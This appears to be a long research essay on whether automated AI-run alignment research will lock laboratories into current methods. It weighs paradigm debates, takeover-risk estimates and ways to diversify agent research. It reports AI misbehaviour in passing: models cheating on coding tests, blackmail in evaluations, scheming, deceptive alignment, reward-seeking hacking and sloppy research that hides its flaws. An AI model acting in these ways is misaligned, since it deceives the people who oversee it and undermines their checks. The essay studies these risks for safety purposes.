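| Case | r | D | F | T | Expected gain | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive labour | 100 | 2 | 60 | 5 | 2 | No |
| Cheap labour | 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 49.7 | Yes |
| Cheap labour, scarce computing power | 100 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.7 | No |
| Cheap labour, slow validation | 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | No |

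The laboratory should test only rivals with better than a 1 in 8 chance of success when labour is expensive, but a chance of 1 in 1,900 is enough when labour is cheap. It could then try ideas that almost everyone expected to fail. This difference is the best argument against the third premise.

In the third case, the agents write code for a tenth of the old cost, but the laboratory has no more computing power, so it can't run more experiments or make the test cheaper. Testing the rival is then not quite worthwhile. Slightly different numbers would reverse that result, but on its own, a tenfold fall in the switching cost clearly does much less to justify a test than it does alongside more experiments and cheaper tests.

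In the fourth case, validation takes the whole year. Even if labour were free and F and T fell to zero, the laboratory would gain nothing, because it could not use the rival until the period was over. Validation has to be very slow to have this effect, since with the other cheap-labour figures a test is worthwhile until D reaches about 11.8 months.

But the period may be much shorter than a year. Hobbhahn's range for it starts at three months, which is less than the time between Bun's merge and its stable release. Validating a new alignment method could easily take longer than that, because researchers would have no existing test suite to check when they had finished.

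The model also assumes that the test is always right. Suppose the laboratory tests 1,000 rivals, of which 50 are better. If the test passes all 50 and a tenth of the rest, 145 rivals go on to validation, and only about a third of them are better. One team spending two months on each would need about 24 years to validate them all. More agents would make this queue longer unless they could also do the validation reliably.

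Computing power and validation time therefore matter more than the cost of code. They matter least when researchers can keep the old measure of success and test the new method on small models, as they could with many variants of RLHF. For such changes, the third premise is probably already false. It remains plausible for a method that needs both a new measure and a large model to test it, especially if the laboratory starts looking for that measure only after the critical period has begun.

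## Whether alignment needs a new paradigm

The fourth premise of the lock-in argument is that extending current methods will not provide everything safety needs. It is the hardest of the four to test because the systems it concerns do not exist yet. If it is false, agents that spend years on RLHF variants and better monitors will be doing the right work.

### Two views of how fields advance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued about whether alignment needs a new paradigm in 2025, in the comments under one of Wentworth's essays. Wentworth thinks a research field nearly always has a central problem that a particular technique or paradigm eventually solves. He thinks work on smaller problems within an earlier paradigm will probably not carry over to the one that solves the central problem.

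Greenblatt replied that many fields advance through small, compatible improvements, and gave AI capabilities research as an example. Different teams work on training data, network architecture, optimisers and hardware without needing to know much about one another's work, and the gains mostly multiply. If five teams each make their part 20% better, the whole improves by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Greenblatt also mentioned medicine, education and computer chess. In all these fields, paradigm changes have only occasionally made earlier work obsolete.

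Wentworth answered that deep learning now advances through small improvements only because researchers have already solved its central problem. Greenblatt pointed out that many people did not notice when that happened, and some may still not accept it. Alignment researchers might likewise be unable to tell whether their basic approach is good enough, and could reasonably bet on it before they know. That is a fair defence of working on current methods, but the same difficulty means researchers may not notice if they haven't solved the central problem.

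A mechanical engineer in the discussion thought that whether alignment needs a new paradigm depends on how well people understand the requirements. Someone designing a surgical robot must first find out which instruments it has to hold and how far it has to move. If those requirements are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In standardised work, such as heating and ventilation, engineers know the requirements and can concentrate on many small improvements. Alignment looks more like the surgical robot, since researchers still disagree about what would count as a solution.

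Part of the disagreement is about how developers will build AI rather than how they will align it. Wentworth considered it extremely obvious that paradigm shifts will make much current safety work obsolete before superintelligence arrives. A vastly superhuman machine might not run on neural networks or reason in human language, and Wentworth could not think of any present alignment technique that would plausibly work on it. Greenblatt agreed about the most extreme machines but thought that scaled-up machine learning might produce wildly superhuman AI first. Developers could also deliberately stay with deep learning, even if another design were more competitive, so that their alignment tools still applied. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely.

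Staying with deep learning for that reason would not be lock-in, because the motive would be safety and not past investment. But one company would struggle to do this while its rivals moved to a more powerful design.

### Whether a safe handover requires a full solution

Before superintelligence, developers may hand over all technical and strategic work to AIs that are better than people at every cognitive task. Greenblatt's main claim was that alignment probably would not need a new paradigm before this handoff. Afterwards, the AIs would be responsible for finding new paradigms. The developers would not have to check whether each piece of the AIs' alignment research would survive a change of paradigm, because they could judge the AIs' reasoning and research taste in other ways. Greenblatt thought that careful, laborious use of current strategies, with many experiments, could reduce the risk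 of handing off to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and was open to arguments for a considerably lower figure.

Wentworth objected that the AIs would produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine in a shallow review but isn't. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, quotes Wentworth's scenario. A laboratory builds an AI that can greatly speed up research and asks it to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The AI returns a plausible answer. The alignment staff have only worked on near-term systems and cannot safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so they believe it, and nobody finds the mistake in time.

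Wentworth argues that to avoid this, developers would have to be able to tell slop from good research and ensure that the AIs' more powerful successors also stayed aligned. Wentworth considers these two problems the core of aligning superintelligence, which would mean that developers had to solve the hard part before a handover was safe.

Greenblatt then asked whether a handover to aliens, or to some other group of humans, would also require a full solution first. Wentworth replied that aliens would kill people through slop, while with humans it would depend on the details. Wentworth therefore seems to allow that some minds could take over the work before anyone had solved the whole problem. The remaining question is whether today's methods can produce AIs that are more like trustworthy colleagues than like aliens.

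The total risk also depends on whether alignment gets easier or harder with each generation of AI. Suppose the first generation has a 10% chance of failing to align its successor, and that chance halves each time because better AIs do better alignment research. The total risk over ten generations is about 19%, and further generations add almost nothing. If the chance starts at only 1% but doubles each time, the total exceeds 80% by the seventh generation. Greenblatt's position depends on something like the first pattern, in which most of the risk comes at the start. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum capability needed, which makes sense if the first handover is the riskiest.

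If the risk were 25%, better methods could still reduce it a great deal. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives later estimates of the risk of AI takeover, from 7% under the most determined plan to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. These estimates depend on politics and spending as well as on methods, so they do not simply replace the 25% figure, but they suggest that Greenblatt expects more effort to reduce the risk substantially.

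One reader of Demski's post thought slop was the wrong thing to worry about, because companies might build superintelligence even if the AIs honestly answered "I don't know", and some people already believe they have solved alignment without AI's help. The reader also asked why an AI with worthless safety ideas would have good ideas for improving itself. Demski answered that developers can quickly test the short-term effects of a change. They discard ideas that fail, so the ones that cause trouble later are those that seemed to work. An agent that hill-climbs on a benchmark selects ideas the same way.

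### Which kinds of research people can check

If people could reliably recognise good alignment research, slop would be a much smaller problem. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate them.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Score-raising ("number-go-up") | They check whether a number improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
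| Empirical ("normal science") | They run experiments, test predictions and sometimes check proofs | Showing that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
| Conceptual | They think and argue about it | Defining agency, identifying new threats, assembling an overall safety argument |

Conceptual research, in this sense, need not involve deeper ideas than the other categories. Carlsmith's example is Einstein's work on relativity, a major conceptual breakthrough that does not count as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Research can also change category. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to serve a hidden goal, was mostly studied through theoretical argument until models became capable enough for experiments.

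A new paradigm can be easy to check. For example, parameter decomposition changes the basic unit of explanation, but researchers can still test its explanations by deleting parts of a network and measuring the effect. Automated researchers could do this kind of work if someone set them up for it. A paradigm is harder to check if its advantages would appear only in systems that nobody can safely build.

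Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence will require much more conceptual research. The nearer goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build one mainly through the kind of empirical work they already do. They would not have to do much of the conceptual research first, just as developers would not need to do a great deal of physics to build an AI that could automate physics. An alignment MVP also does not imply a handover in Greenblatt's sense, because people could keep checking its work.

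Automated empirical research could help with the rest by testing ways of checking research. In one experiment Carlsmith proposes, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists who do not know string theory well would try to obtain those results with the AI's help, using debates between AIs or some other method of oversight. Another experiment would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helped people find the mistakes they had missed. Agents could run thousands of variations and improve the methods that worked.

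This is a good reply to the claim that humans must solve the conceptual problems before automation is useful. The doubtful step is the last one, from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments are harder to run in fields such as philosophy, but notes that analytic philosophers often agree about whether an objection is forceful even when they disagree about the conclusion. Alignment researchers may agree less, judging by how often they disagreed about research proposals in *TASTE*.

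### The case that alignment looks solvable

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is more confident about current methods. Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was worried in early 2025, when companies were training models with much more reinforcement learning and some of those models lied or cheated on coding tests. But over six months of 2025, each new generation of Claude did better on Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Leike calls the audits a very imperfect measure, but the best available.

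Leike was most impressed by how well simple remedies worked, such as the extra training that nearly eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of this training carried over poorly to unfamiliar situations, but the changes that improved later models were also well within the existing approach.

Leike also says this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving a model would feel more like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike considers this problem unsolved and reports little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, though Anthropic's research on scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI) focused on them for much of 2025.

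Leike's way around this resembles Carlsmith's. Rather than align superintelligence directly, people need only build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves. Since its work would be at human level, they could understand it. If humans could eventually solve the whole problem, the model could too. If the model lacked research taste, developers could train it on examples of good judgement, or let it try many ideas and repeat the interesting experiments. Leike adds that researchers spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions based on taste.

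The last point is a weak answer to lock-in, because a decision about direction may take an afternoon and then commit a thousand agents for months. Letting agents try many ideas helps only if the ideas differ and someone can recognise a good one. Leike also says researchers can measure progress in weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, the score used in Anthropic's experiment with nine agents. One reader replied that the score can be computed but does not reflect the hard problem it is supposed to represent.

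Other researchers share much of Leike's optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. But the article also reports that Leike, Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agreed that overseeing systems smarter than humans remains the crucial problem.

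"Bumpers", a plan Anthropic published on its alignment blog in 2025, argues that ordinary training might well produce a misaligned system, but that some existing technique could probably detect the problem before the system caused unrecoverable harm. Developers could then try again.

### The chance that current methods break down together

Christiano (2026), who has returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is less sure that detection would be enough. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. By this he means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work from an AI without the AI taking over.

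The estimate rests on how closely the methods depend on one another. Some researchers adjust training to make models generalise well, but these adjustments could all fail if sufficiently capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details. Others build monitors and controls, which stop working when people cannot recognise an attack even after another AI points it out. Better detection would reveal a problem, but to fix it developers would have only these same two kinds of method, which might no longer work. They could also slow down, which Christiano expects to gain them months or years, not decades.

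Christiano doubts that people could wait for this to happen and then look for a new approach. AI advice on strategy and concepts might still be slop, and people would have little attention to spare while dealing with immediate threats. They also might not learn much from the failure, because Christiano sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward and one that tries to take over a government.

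ARC is working on a possible replacement for the current paradigm. Its researchers want to explain mechanistically why a trained network behaves as it does, predict from the explanation how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to define a better training objective. Christiano gives the work about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

These estimates do not support abandoning current methods. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but Christiano thinks AI might still take over because developers used them badly. Well-prepared pipelines would be valuable in those cases. One critic in the comments thought this estimate was far too generous to existing methods, arguing that most alignment work at companies consists of adding training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique now in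 use has a chance of scaling much further. Nobody has the evidence to settle the number, but even a 20% chance that the fourth premise is true would justify serious work on alternatives.

### Research that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, give a different reason to worry about automated alignment research, assuming that the agents are not sabotaging it. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because people would struggle to write down the rule, but they rarely get it wrong. Deciding how much people can learn about a much more capable model from an experiment on a small one is also fuzzy, and they have no reliable way to check their judgement.

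Another of these tasks is to steer a body of research by deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A laboratory would need this judgement to notice that it was locked in. Bowkis and colleagues argue from the history of science that people are often bad at it, since whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, although they had no evidence for it.

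Physicists abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 paper. Being wrong until then did no serious harm, but a mistaken safety assessment in alignment might lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that alignment researchers cannot rely on trial and error to correct their judgement as physicists can.

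Automation could also make errors harder to find, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it was being tested. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as the work gets harder to check.

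Studies that are each free of errors can still mislead people who combine them. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Ten papers then each report a reassuring result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the results are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

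Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every test as easily as an honest one. With that uncertainty included, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would not reduce it. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, including some that nobody has identified.

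Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, had raised the problem of shared errors in the comments on Leike's post. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and Pfau feared that research by copies of one model would lose this. Pfau added that a project involves too many judgement calls, down to the choice of what to plot, for people to check each one. Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern, but expected a period in which people would still evaluate the important results and could correct the agents through their prompts. Leike also thought that most of the small judgement calls do not matter much. Leike's reply seems right for work that people understand, but it helps less with errors that the reviewers share.

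### How hidden errors and narrow research reinforce each other

Bowkis and colleagues worry about undetected errors. Lock-in is a separate problem, in which alternatives go unexplored, and a laboratory can have either problem without the other. It could try twenty very different approaches and misjudge all of them, or publish only correct papers on sparse autoencoders and never find out that another method would have made its models safer.

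But narrow research makes errors harder to detect. Suppose five of the ten papers in the example had used one method and five another, and each method depended on a separate assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance of scheming would fall from 9% to about 1%. A second method can be worth having even if it is no better than the first, as long as it fails for different reasons. Comparing methods only by their average scores misses this benefit.

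Undetected errors can also keep a laboratory from changing direction. In the earlier example, the rival method would produce 130 units of safety work, the current method would produce 100, and switching would use up 20. If an unnoticed flaw in the benchmark makes the current method appear to produce 115, the gain from switching appears to be only 15, less than the 20 units it would use up, so the laboratory wrongly stays. Agents may eventually write the benchmarks, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that flaws in those benchmarks would be harder to spot and would spread to all research that optimises for them.

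More variety is only a partial remedy, because reviewers know less about unfamiliar methods and may miss more of their errors, at least at first. If agents explored fifty new approaches and people could properly check only five, the laboratory would search more broadly but also accumulate more research it had no good reason to trust.

### What evidence would change people's minds

Better audit scores alone should not change many minds. Christiano points out that an AI that only wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in tests, so passing them doesn't show that it is aligned. Leike answered a similar objection by citing other evidence, including interpretability tools, investigations by researchers and everyday use by millions of people. That evidence strengthens the case that present models are aligned, but it is little help in judging models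 that can deceive the tools, the researchers and the users.

People who trust current methods should worry more if several methods that looked independent began to fail at the same level of capability, or if training kept removing bad behaviour from the tests but not from unfamiliar situations. "Bumpers" would look much less promising if investigators regularly failed to find dangerous goals that other researchers had planted in a model. The investigator agent in *AuditBench* missed many planted behaviours even with the best tools, though a stronger agent might do better.

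Wentworth's side should reconsider if current alignment tools kept working through a real change in how developers build AI. Success in Carlsmith's experiments would also be a reason to reconsider, especially if people with AI help could reliably find conceptual mistakes that had fooled experts. That would make it more plausible that developers could recognise slop before solving the whole alignment problem.

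Experiments could also test whether AIs can be trusted to steer research. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. For example, a model with no information from after 2024 could plan a year of interpretability research. If it proposed the comparison with linear probes, or an equally revealing test, that would support Greenblatt's view that developers can judge an AI's research taste directly. If it planned another year of reducing reconstruction error, that would strengthen Wentworth's case.

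ARC may provide evidence sooner. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that if ARC's technical bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. If the bet succeeds, it would show that a new paradigm was available, but not that current methods were bound to fail. If it fails, there would be one fewer of the few candidate replacements, and the dispute between Wentworth and Greenblatt would be largely unchanged.

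## Ways to prepare without fixing the direction

Laboratories will have to put their research agents to work before anyone knows whether alignment needs a new paradigm. They can prepare in ways that leave the choice of method open, but all of these take staff time or computing power, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Tools and scores that suit many methods

A laboratory can start by building software for scheduling experiments and a set of models with known hidden flaws, and leave the SAE library until later. An agent then has less reason to choose SAEs on its first day. The drawback is delay, since assets that don't favor one method usually take longer to build.

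Before paying for an asset, staff could name three approaches with little in common and ask whether the asset would be useful for each. This check takes almost no effort, but it covers only approaches that somebody can already name.

Scores can also leave the choice of method open, for example by measuring how often a model deceives users in unfamiliar situations, which agents can reduce by any method. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) suggests that people set the goals for research agents and reward independently validated progress, but let the agents choose the methods. Törnberg warns that such rewards can still encourage narrow optimisation and lead agents to neglect unexpected discoveries.

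Hidden tests make narrow optimisation easier to catch. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested language models on optimisation tasks such as packing circles and finding short routes. The models could see one score while they worked, but their final answers were scored on a stricter hidden test. On three of nine tasks, the two scores produced different rankings. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also held back a benchmark and an automated audit from their agents. However, hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, because each time a laboratory uses one to choose between methods, it favours methods that happen to suit that test. Someone therefore has to keep writing new tests.

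No outcome score can reward a method whose advantages would appear only in systems far more capable than today's.

### Work that automation will reach last

In November 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a proposal to shift effort away from experiments altogether. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is the engineering of a particular system, such as auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual, although researchers now usually do it alongside their experiments.

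Empirical alignment research needs many of the same skills as capabilities research, which companies are already automating. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects empirical work to be automated anyway and sees little reason to hurry it. But once experiments are easy to run, good metrics become more valuable, because agents will optimize whatever metric people give them. Cotton-Barratt would put effort into choosing those metrics and into automating conceptual research, for example by curating training data, building software that gets better conceptual work out of existing models, and writing benchmarks for conceptual skill. Such benchmarks are difficult to write because conceptual work gives no verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt also calls automating conceptual research somewhat fraught, because it could contribute to dangerous technologies.

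Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reached a similar conclusion in March. Africa thinks the bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions, such as defining deceptive alignment well enough to be confident that an evaluation tests for it. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered had explicitly not found the right questions. Africa recommends that funders stop paying people to carry out well-specified experiments and pay for research judgement instead. Africa expects AI to almost fully automate the experimental work within 6 to 12 months, but not to substantially automate research judgement within 18. The forecast for experimental work looks a little early, because in October OpenAI's agents still often failed at delegated tasks or needed help with them.

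The argument is a strong reason not to spend staff time on SAE pipelines that an agent will soon be able to write in days. It is weaker if general research skill does not carry over to safety work. GPT-6 Astra did worse on some tasks when OpenAI described them as safety research, so a laboratory can't assume that a model good at capabilities research will also be good at alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated empirical researchers could help automate the rest of alignment research, which is also a reason to hurry, especially if the critical period lasts only a few months.

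### Keeping agents from copying one another

A laboratory can also try to widen the search directly. Assigning research directions to Anthropic's agents helped them with weak-to-strong supervision, but giving them different human ideas did not help with jailbreaks, and novelty filters had mixed results. Later experiments suggest that both where agents start and what they read during the search matter.

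At Microsoft Research, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The runs levelled off at scores from 68 to 100, and each stayed close to its early ideas, even with much more computing power. The remedy that Cai and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. Start four agents, give each about 6% of the computing budget, and continue with the one that scores best.
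2. After a third of the budget, make four copies of its files and give each copy to an agent with an empty conversation history.
3. Give each of these agents another 6%, continue with the best and discard the rest.
4. Do the same after two-thirds of the budget.

This method averaged 0.78 across 13 tasks, with scores rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs. Clearing the history and branching each helped a little alone, but much more together. The agents abandoned nine of the twelve branches, so about 54% of the budget went to discarded work, yet the method still scored highest on 12 of the 13 tasks. A single long run did better on the other task, a code-breaking problem.

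This is good evidence that agents should restart regularly. It is less encouraging for new paradigms, because each branch has to score well after 6% of the budget, so a method that needed 20% to show any promise would always lose.

*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps more branches of research going. One coordinating agent reads summaries of all the work, but the agents doing the research see only the branch they are building on. Virk and colleagues chose this arrangement because agents that share all their results tend to drop their own directions and work on improving the best result so far. In one case study, their agents made a language model generate text 4.58 times as fast, compared with 2.26 times for agents with a shared memory and 1.80 times for a single agent. The coordinator had to leave the ideas to the other agents, because otherwise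 it got stuck on its own ideas. A laboratory's project list could similarly keep agents stuck on the laboratory's ideas.

Adding agents to a group does much less to diversify its research proposals. In measurements by Chen and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, the effective number of different proposals rose only from about 3.1 with three agents to 3.3 with seven.

Different underlying models are a more promising source of variety. Ann and colleagues used Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models, and each was best on at least one task. Every team built from a single model scored zero on at least one task, while the mixed team never did. But once the models read one another's full solutions, the average distance between their answers fell by 27% in a single round. In a controlled comparison, the mixed team's advantage nearly vanished when the researchers left out one mathematical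 task.

Other results conflict on whether mixing models helps. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents from one model family agree with each other more than agents from different families do, so a mixed team should share fewer errors. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), however, mixed teams did worse than their best single-model counterpart in six of eight comparisons. Those teams were small models debating questions with known answers, and in a debate a wrong agent can talk a right one out of its answer. It seems best to have different models propose and check work separately, and to compare their conclusions only then. A company would still have to decide whether to let a competitor's model see its research.

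### Whether the extra variety is real

Agents may learn to get past novelty filters by describing old ideas in new words. In the Singapore experiments, groups playing experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, with an effective number of 4.65, compared with 8.08 for groups playing junior researchers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that pushing GPT-4o towards eccentric product ideas made them more spread out but still clustered, and that people working without AI had the most varied ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that narrowness is built into current models and that adding more agents would not fix it.

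Training may change this more than prompting does. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained to propose original research. Its coverage of seven broad types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943 out of 1, equivalent to about 1.4 more types. The kinds of research it proposed really did change, though nobody had to carry the proposals out. Cai and colleagues have stronger evidence, because their agents' scores rose as the search widened.

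For safety purposes, a laboratory could count two methods as different when they fail in different cases. Suppose one method finds 80 of 100 planted flaws and another finds 60. If all 60 are among the 80, the second method finds nothing new. If it finds 15 of the 20 flaws the first one missed, the two together find 95. A novelty judge that reads only the proposals cannot tell these situations apart, even if the second method's description is original.

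### How much to reserve for unlike approaches

None of this guarantees that anyone will work on a method that performs poorly at first. A laboratory has to set aside computing power and staff for such methods and decide how much of each to commit.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the current paradigm has a 0.4 probability of failing, alternatives are half as productive, and results grow with the square root of effort, so that twice the results take four times the effort. Work on the current paradigm counts only if the paradigm succeeds, and work on alternatives counts only if it fails. If a share x of the effort goes to alternatives, the expected result is

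0.6√(1 − x) + 0.2√x

where 0.6 is the probability that the current paradigm works and 0.2 is 0.4 × 0.5. The expression is largest when √x / √(1 − x) = 0.2 / 0.6. Squaring both sides gives x / (1 − x) = 1/9, so x is 10%. For any failure probability q, the best share is

x = (0.5q)² / [(0.5q)² + (1 − q)²]

| Probability that the current paradigm fails | Best share for alternatives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
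| 20% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 70% | 58% |

The share of agents rises much faster than the probability. Christiano's estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down would justify a share of only 1.5% to 4.4%, or about 77 to 220 of a laboratory's five thousand agents. Someone who put the chance at 60% would want 1,800. Much of the dispute over preparation is therefore about how likely existing methods are to break down.

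Many people object that diversity spends scarce time on weak ideas. They are right while a method still has plenty of separate work for agents to do, but the objection was probably wrong by the end of Anthropic's week-long experiment, when new submissions had stopped beating the best method. In the illustration, where the alternatives are weak, reserving 10% of effort for them reduces the results from the current paradigm by only about 5%, because the last few hundred agents on a crowded method add little. The first 1% of effort given to the alternatives brings about half of the total gain. If returns diminished more slowly, with results growing as effort to the power of 0.75, the best share for the alternatives would fall from 10% to 1.2%, and if results were proportional to effort, it would be zero.

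Better tools for the alternatives also change the best share to reserve for them. If the alternatives were as productive as the current paradigm, and the current paradigm had a 0.4 probability of failing, the best share would be 31%. But the formula is misleading for very small shares, because a new approach may need a minimum number of people and experiments before it produces anything. A laboratory with a tiny reserve would do better to use it on one or two alternatives than on ten.

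### Who pays for other approaches

When a release is close, a company's managers can easily move reserved agents and staff to urgent work. Much of the money for less common approaches in 2026 has gone to people outside the companies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that started in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, totalling £27 million for research. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The projects cover fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying what rules, incentives and memory limits would make AI systems easier to control. AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer, but according to UK AISI's *The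 Alignment Project*, it is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the grant partly by the need for work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale" the way they are expected to. It calls for foundational work uncorrelated with what the companies do. The reasoning is close to that of the allocation example, and it comes from a company that has invested heavily in the dominant methods.

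A much larger sum went to Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026. It brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how networks learn. Its founders argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They plan to pursue several theoretical and empirical approaches and to automate much of the work. They also expect theory to make automated research easier to check, because a false result would have to be consistent with both the mathematics and the experiments.

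*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the funding into $108 million guaranteed and $52 million that depends on hiring and on Resolution's computing needs. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, called it the organisation's biggest technical AI safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total.

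Putting so much into one organisation could itself reduce variety. Resolution's founders want research directors to have substantial autonomy over direction and hiring, so that teams keep their own ideas. Part of the grant is also for other groups. But the founders acknowledge that they may recruit the same few experienced people other new organisations need, and they worry that urgent short-term work will draw their own staff away from less fashionable approaches.

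### Setting the date and the test in advance

A reserve protects alternatives but does not stop a laboratory from putting the other 90% into a method that no longer works. The laboratory could set a date and a test for each major method while its staff are still unsure of the result. For example, it could decide in January to compare SAEs with the best simple method for finding hidden flaws on June 1, and to move half of the agents working on SAEs to other work if SAEs do not perform better. Google DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority after a similar comparison, but it had not scheduled that comparison in advance.

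Cai and colleagues restart their agents on a fixed schedule because they consider plateau detection fragile. That supports reviewing a team's programme at regular intervals, though closing a programme is much harder than restarting an agent. A manager can postpone a review or argue about the test, so it would help if someone outside the team ran the review.

The same test could end work on a young method too early. For example, parameter decomposition would have lost to SAEs in a comparison on a large model in 2025. A fairer test for a young method is whether it has improved on its own earlier version. Parameter decomposition had improved enough by 2026 to justify more work. The exemption from the first test also needs an end date, or people could keep defending any disappointing method by calling it young.

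### Records of failures and rules for large populations

Abandoned methods are useful only if people know why they were abandoned. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of current research, says the field has "nearly no ratchet" and no common knowledge of which methods researchers have abandoned and why. A useful record would include the model's size, the computing power available and the test that the method failed. Without these details, an agent might never retry, for instance, reinforcement learning on models larger than those in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

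Agents can write such records with very little effort, but reading them can narrow a search, as Chanin noticed with Claude. In SwarmResearch, each agent adds a short summary to a log, and only agents building on its work read it. The coordinator can warn the others if they start repeating old ideas.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system for governing thousands of agents that keeps records of this kind. A person, called the mayor, announces a topic and a budget. Lead agents can submit a proposal or argue in writing for declining, and the system keeps both. Three AI judges separately score each proposal for method, value and boldness, and the best proposals receive computing power. Among the lead agents, "mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend existing results and "skeptics" try to refute them. The agents present their results only at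 intervals, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone learns which one is ahead.

In the first trial, with about ten thousand agents, the mayor asked only for better ways to pretrain language models, but the agents converged on growing a large model from a smaller trained one. The mayor wrote each later call in response to the papers from earlier ones, so the calls became narrower too. When a call named no direction, agents proposed unrelated topics. The wording of the calls may therefore have mattered more than the mavericks.

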